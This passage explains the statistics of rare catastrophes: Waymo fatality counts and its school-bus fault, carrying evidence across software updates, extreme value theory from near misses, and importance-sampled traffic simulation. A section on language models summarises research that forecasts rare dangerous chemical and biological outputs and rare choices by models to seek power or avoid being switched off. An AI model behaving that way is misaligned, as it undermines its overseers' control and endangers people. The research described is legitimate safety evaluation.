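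The right death count depends on what it is for. Counting every death in a crash involving a Waymo gives two. The count could be one if it excluded San Francisco, because the Waymo was only standing in the queue, but included Tempe, because the motorcycle hit the Waymo first. A count of deaths caused by a Waymo's bad driving would probably be zero, since other vehicles did the striking in both crashes.

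It would be unfair to remove the crashes that were not Waymo's fault and then compare the rest with every crash involving human drivers, since many of those drivers were blameless too. But the national death rate counts deaths, not the vehicles involved, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts once even though both cars were in a fatal crash. Waymo illustrates the problem with crashes of all kinds. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because the average crash involved 1.8 vehicles. The national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles is therefore closer to a rate that assigns each death to a single responsible vehicle. A count by involvement should be compared with a higher human figure, and one that fits Waymo's mix of city streets, since the national average includes rural roads and freeways.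 Comparing two deaths with 1.2 is therefore too harsh on Waymo, though it is hard to say by how much.

The choice also changes the results for less serious crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

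Fault is hard to assign when the car's mistake is to stop. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely. A fifth, an SUV, collided with a pickup truck while trying to pass, and the truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison includes a crash only if something touches the Waymo, because police records list only the vehicles in the collision. It would therefore leave out a crash like this one, even though the Waymo's stop helped cause the crash. If someone in the truck had died, the death would not have appeared in a count of crashes in which something touched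 a Waymo, or in a count of crashes in which a Waymo drove into another car.

More miles will eventually settle the comparison with human drivers. If Waymo's total stays at two deaths, the upper bound will fall below 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles once its cars have driven about 525 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, they would reach that total a little over a year after June 2026. With a third death, they would need about 650 million miles.

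### The school-bus fault

These calculations assume that the rate stays constant while the miles accumulate, but Waymo changes its software every few weeks or months. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing even one line of the planning code restarts the count, because nobody can be certain that the change hasn't introduced a new failure. Waymo's trouble with school buses supports their concern, even though most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged.

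American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or holding out its stop arm. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses and then drive on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. Software dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car moved off. The fault appeared only when Waymo combined the old feature with the new prediction method, neither of which was obviously dangerous by itself.

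Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles in July, before the fault existed, so the fault could not have shown up in those miles. The company widely deployed the faulty release in mid-September and finished replacing it on 17 November. It was then driving about two million miles a week, so the release covered perhaps 18 million miles. In that time police or school authorities issued 12 citations for passing buses, or about one for every 1.5 million miles. Averaged over all the miles Waymo had ever driven, the 12 citations would come to fewer than one per eight million miles.

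Counting deaths would have been a very poor way to detect a bad release this quickly. Over 18 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths on average. A version exactly as deadly as they are would have an 81% chance of causing none, and one ten times as deadly would still have a 12% chance. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them would leave too few for each, and it notes that researchers did the same with earlier technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's effect so far, but it gives much weaker evidence about the version now on the road. For that, Waymo relies on a separate safety review before each release.

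Regulators can make the same mistake in the other direction. When NHTSA (2025) opened its investigation in October, it inferred from Waymo's 100 million miles that earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely. Waymo later dated the first known event from the fault to 22 September, so most of those miles were irrelevant to this fault. NHTSA may still have been right about school buses in general, because Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating an increase in such events, which implies there had been some before.

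Waymo said in December 2025 that it believed its software fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and it declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was picking up children. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a different kind of failure, in which the car stopped correctly but a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No" to a prompt about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

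Even if the software fix worked perfectly in this case, the car would still have passed the bus. The catastrophe rate depends on the whole system, including the people who answer the car's questions, so a company can change it by hiring or training staff without changing the code.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency also wants to identify what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

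Eight months without a citation is good evidence of some improvement, but measuring it requires counting the stopped school buses the cars met, rather than miles or months. Cars meet few school buses in the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. If the cars had met 3,000 stopped school buses, with every encounter observed and no violations, the rule of three would put the violation rate below one in a thousand encounters.

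### Freeways, new cities and single actions

An average also reflects where the cars drove. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because the company had too few freeway miles to analyse separately. In 2026, NHTSA announced a recall of 3,871 Waymo driving systems that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

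The problem came back after Waymo took corrective action. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on US 101, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) describes. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides everywhere. The company said that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries. A record of crashes would therefore not include them, even though the state considered them an imminent hazard.

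A new city raises a similar but milder problem. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that seriously injured or killed anyone. Human drivers would have averaged about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. After 5.4 million miles there, Waymo had already found statistically significant reductions in airbag deployments and in injuries generally. These results are good reasons for optimism about Atlanta, assuming serious crashes fall along with minor ones. Snow would be a bigger change than a new city, because none of the five cities in the comparison gets much of it.

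The record gives even less information about a single action, because a fleet-wide average combines the few dangerous decisions with many safe ones. For example, Waymo knew of 12 citations for driving past a stopped school bus with active signals because of the recalled fault. None of those incidents led to a collision, but with only 12 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a collision is 22% per attempt.

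The true risk is presumably far below 22%, since the cars could still detect and brake for children while passing the bus. That judgment is based on knowledge of the sensors and braking, and the count adds almost nothing to it. A safety filter needs an estimate like this one, for a particular action in a particular situation. If it used the fleet's tiny average risk per decision instead, it would let the car pass the bus every time.

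### Carrying evidence over to new software

Assessors can still use the old miles after a software update without pretending the software never changed. One way is conservative Bayesian inference, which uses partial knowledge from before a test without requiring assessors to claim more than they know. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible fatality rate and revises all of them as the miles come in. Few people could defend such a complete set of probabilities. In the conservative version, the assessor supplies only one or two of them, and the analysis assumes the least favourable case for the rest.

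Suppose the assessor wants to know whether the rate is below a limit $p$. From the design work and testing, the assessor already has confidence $\theta$ that the rate is no higher than some much better value $\varepsilon$. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$ if the design work succeeded and barely above $p$ if it failed, because a car barely over the limit is the unsafe car most likely to get through the test. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$ is then at least

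$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

If the limit is the national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and the better value is a fifth of that, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the true rate is no higher than the better value needs 78 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is no higher than the limit. The rule of three requires 250 million miles. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 307 million. The method therefore saves miles only for people who already have good evidence, and its result is no better than the argument for the initial 90%.

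Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and colleagues extended the approach to new versions in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One* (2020). They added the assessor's confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. The simplest way to combine this with confidence in the old version is the union bound from earlier. If the assessor is 95% confident that the old version meets the limit and, having seen the old version's record, 95% confident that the new one is no worse, then the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the new version meets the limit, so the old miles keep most of their value as evidence.

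That value shrinks over a series of updates. After ten updates, each with a 5% chance of having made things worse, the guaranteed confidence falls to 45%, or to 85% if the chance is 1% per update. The real confidence may be much higher, since a later update can repair the damage from an earlier one, but the assessor would need evidence of that.

Littlewood and colleagues show that even if an assessor is *certain* the new version is better, starting its assessment with the old version's probabilities is too optimistic once the new version has driven some miles of its own. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the old version was terrible, and that the update would have turned a terrible car into one only slightly over the limit. A terrible car soon kills people, but one slightly over the limit can drive for a very long time without a death. An assessor who uses the old probabilities will therefore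 think a modest record without deaths has ruled out the bad case when it hasn't.

The method also assumes that the new version drives in the same conditions as the old one, so it could not have justified applying Waymo's city record to freeway construction zones. And it requires a realistic estimate of the chance that an update makes the car more dangerous. Waymo's engineers presumably thought the August 2025 release was an improvement, and it may well have been one overall, despite the school-bus fault. Deaths are too rare to test such a judgement before the next release, so the evidence has to come from more frequent events, such as near misses, or from simulated miles.

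## Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Near misses are much more frequent than crashes, so they could show whether a new software release is dangerous while it is still on the road. For *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025), Anowar, Haque and colleagues filmed nine intersections in Dhaka for two hours each and counted about 141,000 cases in which a pedestrian and a vehicle passed through the same spot within five seconds of each other. The police recorded 36 daytime pedestrian crashes at those intersections over five years.

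Analysts can use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to estimate how often a near miss turns into a crash without crash records. But a small error in the fitted curve can change the estimate by a factor of hundreds, and the method assumes that crashes are just more extreme versions of near misses.

### Fitting the tail

The method starts with a measure of closeness that equals zero in a crash. One such measure, *time to collision*, is how long two road users have before they hit each other if both keep their speed and direction. Another, *post-encroachment time*, is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it.

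The analyst picks a threshold $u$, such as 1.5 seconds, and keeps only the events that came closer than that. Let $Y$ be how far below the threshold an event got, so that an event with a time to collision of 1.2 seconds has $Y = 0.3$. If the threshold is strict enough, then for a very wide class of distributions $Y$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr(Y > y) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \quad \text{or } e^{-y/\sigma} \text{ when } \xi = 0.$$

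The scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly events become rarer as they get closer to a crash. The shape $\xi$ sets whether the tail is heavier or lighter than exponential. If $\xi$ is negative, the tail ends at $y = \sigma/|\xi|$. A crash happens when $Y$ reaches $u$, so the chance that a near miss becomes a crash is $(1 + \xi u/\sigma)^{-1/\xi}$. Multiplying this chance by the number of near misses per hour gives the crash rate.

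Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds, the scale is 0.15 seconds and a junction averages ten near misses an hour, day and night:

| Tail shape $\xi$ | Chance that a near miss becomes a crash | Crashes at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 26 a year |
| 0 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4 a year |
| −0.05 | $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 every 12 years |
| −0.10 | 0 | none, ever |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of about 300, yet the data are barely enough to distinguish between them. With $n$ near misses, the standard error of the shape is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the shape is close to zero, so a 95% margin of ±0.05 requires about 1,500 near misses.

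Even so, near misses save time. To estimate this junction's crash rate to within a factor of two, an analyst needs roughly 14,000 near misses, allowing for errors in both the scale and the shape of the Pareto curve, which takes about two months of continuous filming. Reaching the same precision by counting crashes takes about eight crashes, or two years. Near misses are 22,000 times as frequent as crashes here, but using them is only about twelve times as fast, and even that assumes the Pareto curve is exactly right all the way to zero.

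The choice of threshold is another source of error. A loose threshold lets in ordinary events that distort the tail, while a strict one leaves too few events to fit. Analysts usually judge it by eye from diagnostic plots, or keep a fixed share of the events, such as the most extreme 5% or 12%. In *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*, Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this judgement by having the model estimate the threshold along with its other parameters. They used 11 hours of video of rear-end near misses at three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, and report better crash estimates than with the usual ways of choosing a threshold.

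Their model still needs an assumption about how the less extreme events are distributed, and they tried five. At the first intersection, the baseline threshold ranged from 1.20 to 1.66 seconds depending on that assumption, and the shape from −0.29 to −0.48. This is a big range when a change of 0.1 can matter so much, although the lognormal version fit the data much better than the others.

Even in the best version, the central estimates for the first intersection (a threshold of 1.52 seconds, a scale of 0.59 and a shape of −0.39) make crashes impossible, because the tail ends about a hundredth of a second short of a crash. All three intersections had crashes on record. If only the shape changes, to the upper end of its 95% interval (−0.355), about one near miss in 900 becomes a crash. The full model averages over many plausible shapes, so it does not predict zero crashes, but its prediction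 depends heavily on how much of that interval allows them.

### Leeds and Dhaka

One way to test the predictions is to compare them with crash records. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, did this for five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated the near misses because they wanted a method that planners could use before anyone builds the road. A model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries controlled the simulated cars. They ran five one-hour simulations of each intersection, with traffic matching the weekday morning peak, and fitted tail distributions to the times to collision.

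They used the data in two ways. One was to fit a tail to each run and average the five predictions. The other was to pool the runs and fit a single tail. The table gives the results for four of the intersections, in crashes per year:

| Intersection | Police records, 2021–2023 (95% interval) | Average of five fits | Single pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 (0.21 to 2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08 to 2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 |
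| d | 2.67 (1.15 to 5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01 to 1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The averaged predictions fell inside the interval at all five intersections, and the pooled predictions did at three. This is a good result for a method that used no crash records and no video of the intersections. Two older simulation models, in which vehicles follow fixed rules, gave only zeros or invalid fits with their default settings.

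However, this is weaker evidence than "five out of five" suggests. Three years of records at a junction with one crash a year leave a very wide interval, and a guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every intersection would also have scored five out of five. The averaged predictions were off by an average of 0.61 crashes a year, whereas a flat guess of one a year would have been off by 0.53, though the guesser would need some crash records to know that one a year was about right. At intersection b, the two ways of using the same simulated hours give results that differ by a factor of nearly 200. At intersection c, the pooled tail stops before it reaches zero, which implies that crashes are impossible there, although the police had recorded two.

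Liu and colleagues also scaled their results up by the number of hours in a year, which assumes as many crashes per hour at three in the morning as at rush hour. That should make their predictions too high, so they may match the records partly because other errors cancel this one out.

The Dhaka predictions were much further off. When Anowar and colleagues put their preferred model into the standard crash-risk formula, it predicted 388,392 pedestrian crashes in five years, or more than 200 a day, compared with the 36 on record. They attribute the error to pedestrians in Dhaka routinely stepping through small gaps in slow traffic. A half-second gap that a pedestrian has chosen doesn't indicate the same crash risk as one left by a driver braking in panic.

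To correct this, they counted only the risk above a baseline, which they set at 1.45 standard deviations above the average for all traffic-light cycles. The prediction fell to 40.57 crashes, which is close to 36. But they chose 1.45 themselves and advise other researchers to recalibrate it for each location, and the six other models they tried predicted anywhere from 0 to 698 crashes. The adjustment shrinks the prediction by a factor of nearly 10,000, so it needs testing at intersections that weren't used to choose it. The paper is also a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

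### "Almost an accident"

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye argue that the link between "almost an accident" and "an accident" probably fails in rare, difficult cases. Their objection applies to any use of extreme value theory to estimate crashes from near misses, because the method treats a crash as a point further along the same curve. Suppose a car's near misses come from pulling into tight gaps, while its fatal crashes come from failing to detect people lying in the road. The car doesn't brake for a person it can't detect, so its near misses give little or no warning of those deaths.

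The Leeds comparison is a partial reply, since crash counts estimated from near misses alone were about right. But the crashes were mostly ordinary ones involving human drivers, and they happened about once per junction per year. They also included every severity from damaged bumpers upwards, and Liu and colleagues had too few crashes to predict the serious ones separately. To get a catastrophe rate, we also need to estimate how many crashes kill or seriously injure somebody.

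The same study also contains evidence for Mobileye's side. At intersection d, the simulated cars crashed 27 times in five simulated hours, equivalent to 47,304 crashes a year. The tails fitted to their near misses predicted two to four a year. Liu and colleagues think the crashes were unrealistic because the model's training data contained hardly any, so it had never learned how people crash. The simulated near misses gave a fair estimate for real drivers in Leeds but underestimated the simulated cars' own crashes by a factor of more than 10,000. A self-driving car that relies on trained models may have more in common with those simulated cars than with a human driver.

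Companies that test self-driving cars with a human safety driver can count another kind of near miss, the *disengagement*, in which the human takes over from the software. A company can keep its count low by testing on easy roads, and the link between disengagements and accidents is no more certain than it is for other near misses.

Takeovers can fall much more than the underlying crash rate. Suppose a car has a common fault that leads to 100 takeovers per 100,000 miles, of which one in 1,000 would otherwise have ended in a crash. It also has a rare fault that leads to one takeover over the same distance, and half of such takeovers would otherwise have ended in a crash. Without the safety driver, the car would have 0.6 crashes per 100,000 miles. If engineers fix the common fault, takeovers fall by 99%, but this crash rate falls by only a sixth, to 0.5.

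Researchers have nevertheless fitted trends to disengagements. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists several such studies, including one that concluded from falling disengagement rates that self-driving cars were becoming more reliable. Some use models that extrapolate how software improves as engineers fix its bugs. Zhao and colleagues warn that nobody can trust these models in advance, and that the models are especially problematic for software that already fails very rarely.

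They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one of these barely improves the reliability of most software. But in a car, a fault that killed somebody once every 5,000 years of driving would cause $2.3 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths an hour, which is 23 times Mobileye's target for all causes combined. Test drivers would probably never have to take over because of it.

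### Rare outputs from language models

The developer of a language model has a similar problem, because it may test the model on a thousand queries before a release that then answers billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to forecast failures too rare to appear in such small tests. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested its models.

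A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the bad output the query's *elicitation probability*. A developer can estimate it by repeating the query many times or, if the bad output is one exact sentence, compute it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word. A query that got a refusal but had a one in 1,000 chance of getting dangerous instructions is a near miss. The elicitation probability is a better measure than anything available for traffic because it is the chance of failure, whereas a time to collision of half a second is only a sign of danger.

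Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. The forecast assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ that come from a straight-line fit to the ten highest-scoring test queries. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then shrinks $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing the bad output, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more steps take it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is a chance of about one in 60.

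Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries. They fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits one curve to all the test queries instead of only the worst, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

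A real attacker would accept any wording of the instructions, so a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. The forecast errors were much smaller in this test, at 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues then tried a different kind of failure, in which the model chooses to seek power or to avoid being switched off. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked multiple-choice questions under each. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no tested prompt had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also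 be a poor guide to what it does in open-ended work.

The forecasts depend on the deployed model getting the same kind of queries as the tested one. Attackers who adapt after each refusal break this assumption, and so do customers who find new uses for the model. Mobileye's objection is similar. The elicitation probability measures the danger of a query correctly, but the worst queries after release may come from a source that the test never sampled.

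Small samples are another weakness. With only ten points on the line, a few unusual queries can change its slope, and a test set that is too small may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. Going from 100 test queries to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while going from a thousand queries to a billion takes six. They expect the line to continue, but nobody has checked, because that would require generating the billion queries.

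For a developer with a fixed risk limit, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. The forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. But releasing a model only when its forecast is below the limit favors models whose forecasts are too low, so the share of underestimates among released models could be well above 34%.

Even if no single query is very risky, many queries together can be. If a million queries each have a one in a million chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk separately, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

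## Simulating traffic in which rare crashes are made frequent

Forecasts from near misses or test queries extrapolate beyond what anyone has observed. A simulator can produce the crashes themselves, but in a realistic one they are as rare as on real roads. If simulated drivers crash about three times per million miles, as real drivers do in Michigan, a computer must simulate about ten million miles to produce thirty crashes, and more for a car that crashes less often.

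Researchers at the University of Michigan make the other vehicles in the simulator behave dangerously much more often than real drivers do, then correct the crash count to account for this. The correction is mathematically sound, and the method has cut the number of simulated trips by a factor of a thousand or more. But the corrected rate is still only the rate in the simulator. The difference between how often something happens there and how often it happens in the world, known as the *simulation gap*, is hard to measure for events this rare.

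### Importance sampling

Statisticians call the correction *importance sampling*. Let $x$ stand for everything the surrounding traffic does on a trip, $P(x)$ for its probability in normal traffic and $q(x)$ for its probability in the altered, more dangerous traffic. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\Pr(\text{crash}) = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x).$$

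The right-hand side is an average over the altered traffic, in which each crash counts as $P(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. To estimate it, the tester simulates $n$ trips in the altered traffic, adds up these weights for the trips that ended in a crash, and divides by $n$.

For example, suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and 1% of those cut-ins lead to a crash. The true rate is then one crash per million trips. If the simulated drivers cut in on 10% of trips instead, cut-ins are 1,000 times too frequent, so each crash gets a weight of 1/1,000. In 10,000 trips there are about 1,000 cut-ins and ten crashes, and the estimate is $10 \times 0.001 / 10{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, which matches the true rate. Plain simulation would need about ten million trips to produce ten crashes.

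To set the weights correctly, the tester must know how often cut-ins happen in real traffic. If they are three times as frequent as the tester believes, the simulation still produces ten crashes and the estimate is still one in a million, but the true rate is three in a million. Simulating more trips doesn't correct the error. After a million trips and about 1,000 crashes, the 95% interval would run from 0.94 to 1.06 per million, which excludes the true rate.

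Suppose instead that there is a second kind of crash, in which somebody runs a red light. It also happens once per million trips, never together with a cut-in, so the true total is two per million. The table compares the errors:

| Situation | True rate per million trips | Estimate from 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator is right | 1 | about 1 |
| Real cut-ins are three times as frequent | 3 | about 1 |
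| Red-light crashes are simulated, but no more often than in reality | 2 | about 1 in 99% of studies, about 112 in the rest |
| Red-light crashes are missing from the simulator | 2 | about 1 |

In the third row, a red-light crash has less than a 1% chance of turning up in 10,000 trips, and if it does, it counts as slightly more than one crash. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many studies, but almost every individual study gives half the true rate.

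Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper bound that allows for such surprises. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the runs from the dangerous distribution and the rest from the normal one, which keeps every weight below $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. If $\bar Z$ is the weighted estimate from $N$ runs and $V$ is the variance of the weighted results, then with confidence $1-\beta$ the true failure probability is at most

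$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W.$$

In a simulated test of cruise control, this bound approached the true failure rate roughly in proportion to $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for the usual bound from plain sampling. This helps when failures are fairly common. But at 95% confidence the last term alone is at least $8.6/N$, so proving a rate below one in a million takes at least 8.6 million runs, however the tester chooses them. For the 10,000 trips in the example, the bound would be about one in a thousand. If the tester assumes nothing about the 9,000 trips that had no cut-in, the lack of crashes among them shows only that such trips crash less than about once in 3,000. So most of the thousandfold saving depends on assuming that the tester knows where crashes occur.

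### Simulating drivers and their mistakes

The Michigan group's main advance, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), uses simulated drivers built from large recordings of everyday driving. Every tenth of a second, each simulated driver picks one of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of braking or acceleration. The probabilities match what recorded drivers did in similar situations. The group had to replace the driver models in its traffic simulator, SUMO, because SUMO's developers had designed them never to crash. The university also uses sensors to track cars and pedestrians at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023) from CCAT, a transport research centre that helped fund the work.

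Feng and colleagues argued that traffic built entirely from real driving data can represent a car's safety in the real world. That is plausible for ordinary driving, but everyday recordings contain few crashes. In October 2026 the same group addressed this problem in a two-part assessment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, acknowledge that a model which drives realistically may still have the wrong crash rate. (Their lead author is Henry Liu of Michigan, not the Liu who led the Leeds study.)

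They therefore added human error. Earlier research attributes 41% of crashes to recognition failures, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep. The simulator models error as inattention. At every time step, each vehicle has a small probability of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. This is enough to produce dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations, and conflicts at left turns and roundabouts.

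The next step is to tune the errors until the simulated crashes resemble the recorded ones. Let $A_{k,i}$ be the contribution of error $i$ to crashes of type $k$, and $I_i$ a factor that scales the error's probability up or down. The predicted frequency of crash type $k$ is

$$\hat R_k = \sum_i A_{k,i}\,I_i.$$

A program picks the factors that bring these predictions closest to the recorded frequencies. It can at most halve or double each error's probability in one round, because doubling the probability only approximately doubles the crashes that error causes. Then the simulation runs again and the program readjusts the probabilities.

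*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.93 simulated crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types also resembles the one in Ann Arbor. The match mostly shows that the tuning worked, since the tuning was meant to bring the simulated crashes into line with the records. Liu, Wang and colleagues had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times.

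Crash records are also incomplete because drivers leave many crashes unreported, so a simulator tuned to the records probably has drivers who are slightly too careful. Feng and colleagues put the human rate at 1.9 crashes per million miles. If a third of crashes went unreported, the true rate would be 1.5 times the recorded one. An error of that size would hardly matter for a car that is much better or much worse than human drivers, but it could reverse the conclusion about a car close to the limit.

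### Choosing when another car should misbehave

Real traffic is more complicated than the single cut-in of the example. The weight of a whole trip is the product of a ratio for every decision by every other vehicle:

$$\frac{P(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_{t} \frac{P(u_t \mid s_t)}{q(u_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the traffic situation at step $t$ and $u_t$ is what the other vehicles do. A minute of driving has 600 steps. If the altered traffic made every ratio just 1% too high, the product would be nearly 400. Weights that vary this much make the estimate useless, because a handful of trips can dominate the total.

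The Michigan method keeps most of the ratios at exactly 1 by letting only one vehicle at a time drive more dangerously than usual, and only at moments when it could cause a crash, while the others drive normally. To choose that vehicle, the method scores every nearby vehicle at each step and picks the one with the highest score. It calculates the score by multiplying the probability of each possible manoeuvre by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, and adding up the results.

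The chance of a crash in this score is a kind of per-action risk, but the action is the other driver's. It is only a rough estimate, because the simulator uses a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. This doesn't matter much, because the weights correct for a bad choice of manoeuvre. Feng and colleagues state that the result is unbiased as long as every trip that could end in a crash in normal traffic remains possible in the altered traffic. A poor score then makes the final estimate noisier, as in the third row of the table, but still right on average.

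Feng and colleagues then trained a neural network to choose how often the selected vehicle should misbehave. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Nearly all the training data came from moments when nothing the other vehicles did could matter, so the useful signal from the few crashes was lost in noise, a problem they call the *curse of rarity*. They deleted those moments and joined up the rest, a method they call dense learning. In one experiment they removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data learned nothing.

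The training could also bias the estimate. The network got a penalty for each crash that depended on the crash's weight, since large weights make the estimate noisy. If the network trained on traffic it controlled, it could reduce the penalty by avoiding crashes with large weights altogether, and the estimate was then too low. Feng and colleagues prevented this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule, under which the selected vehicle made its dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

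They measured the speed-up as the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

| Test | Runs in normal traffic | Runs in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
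| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

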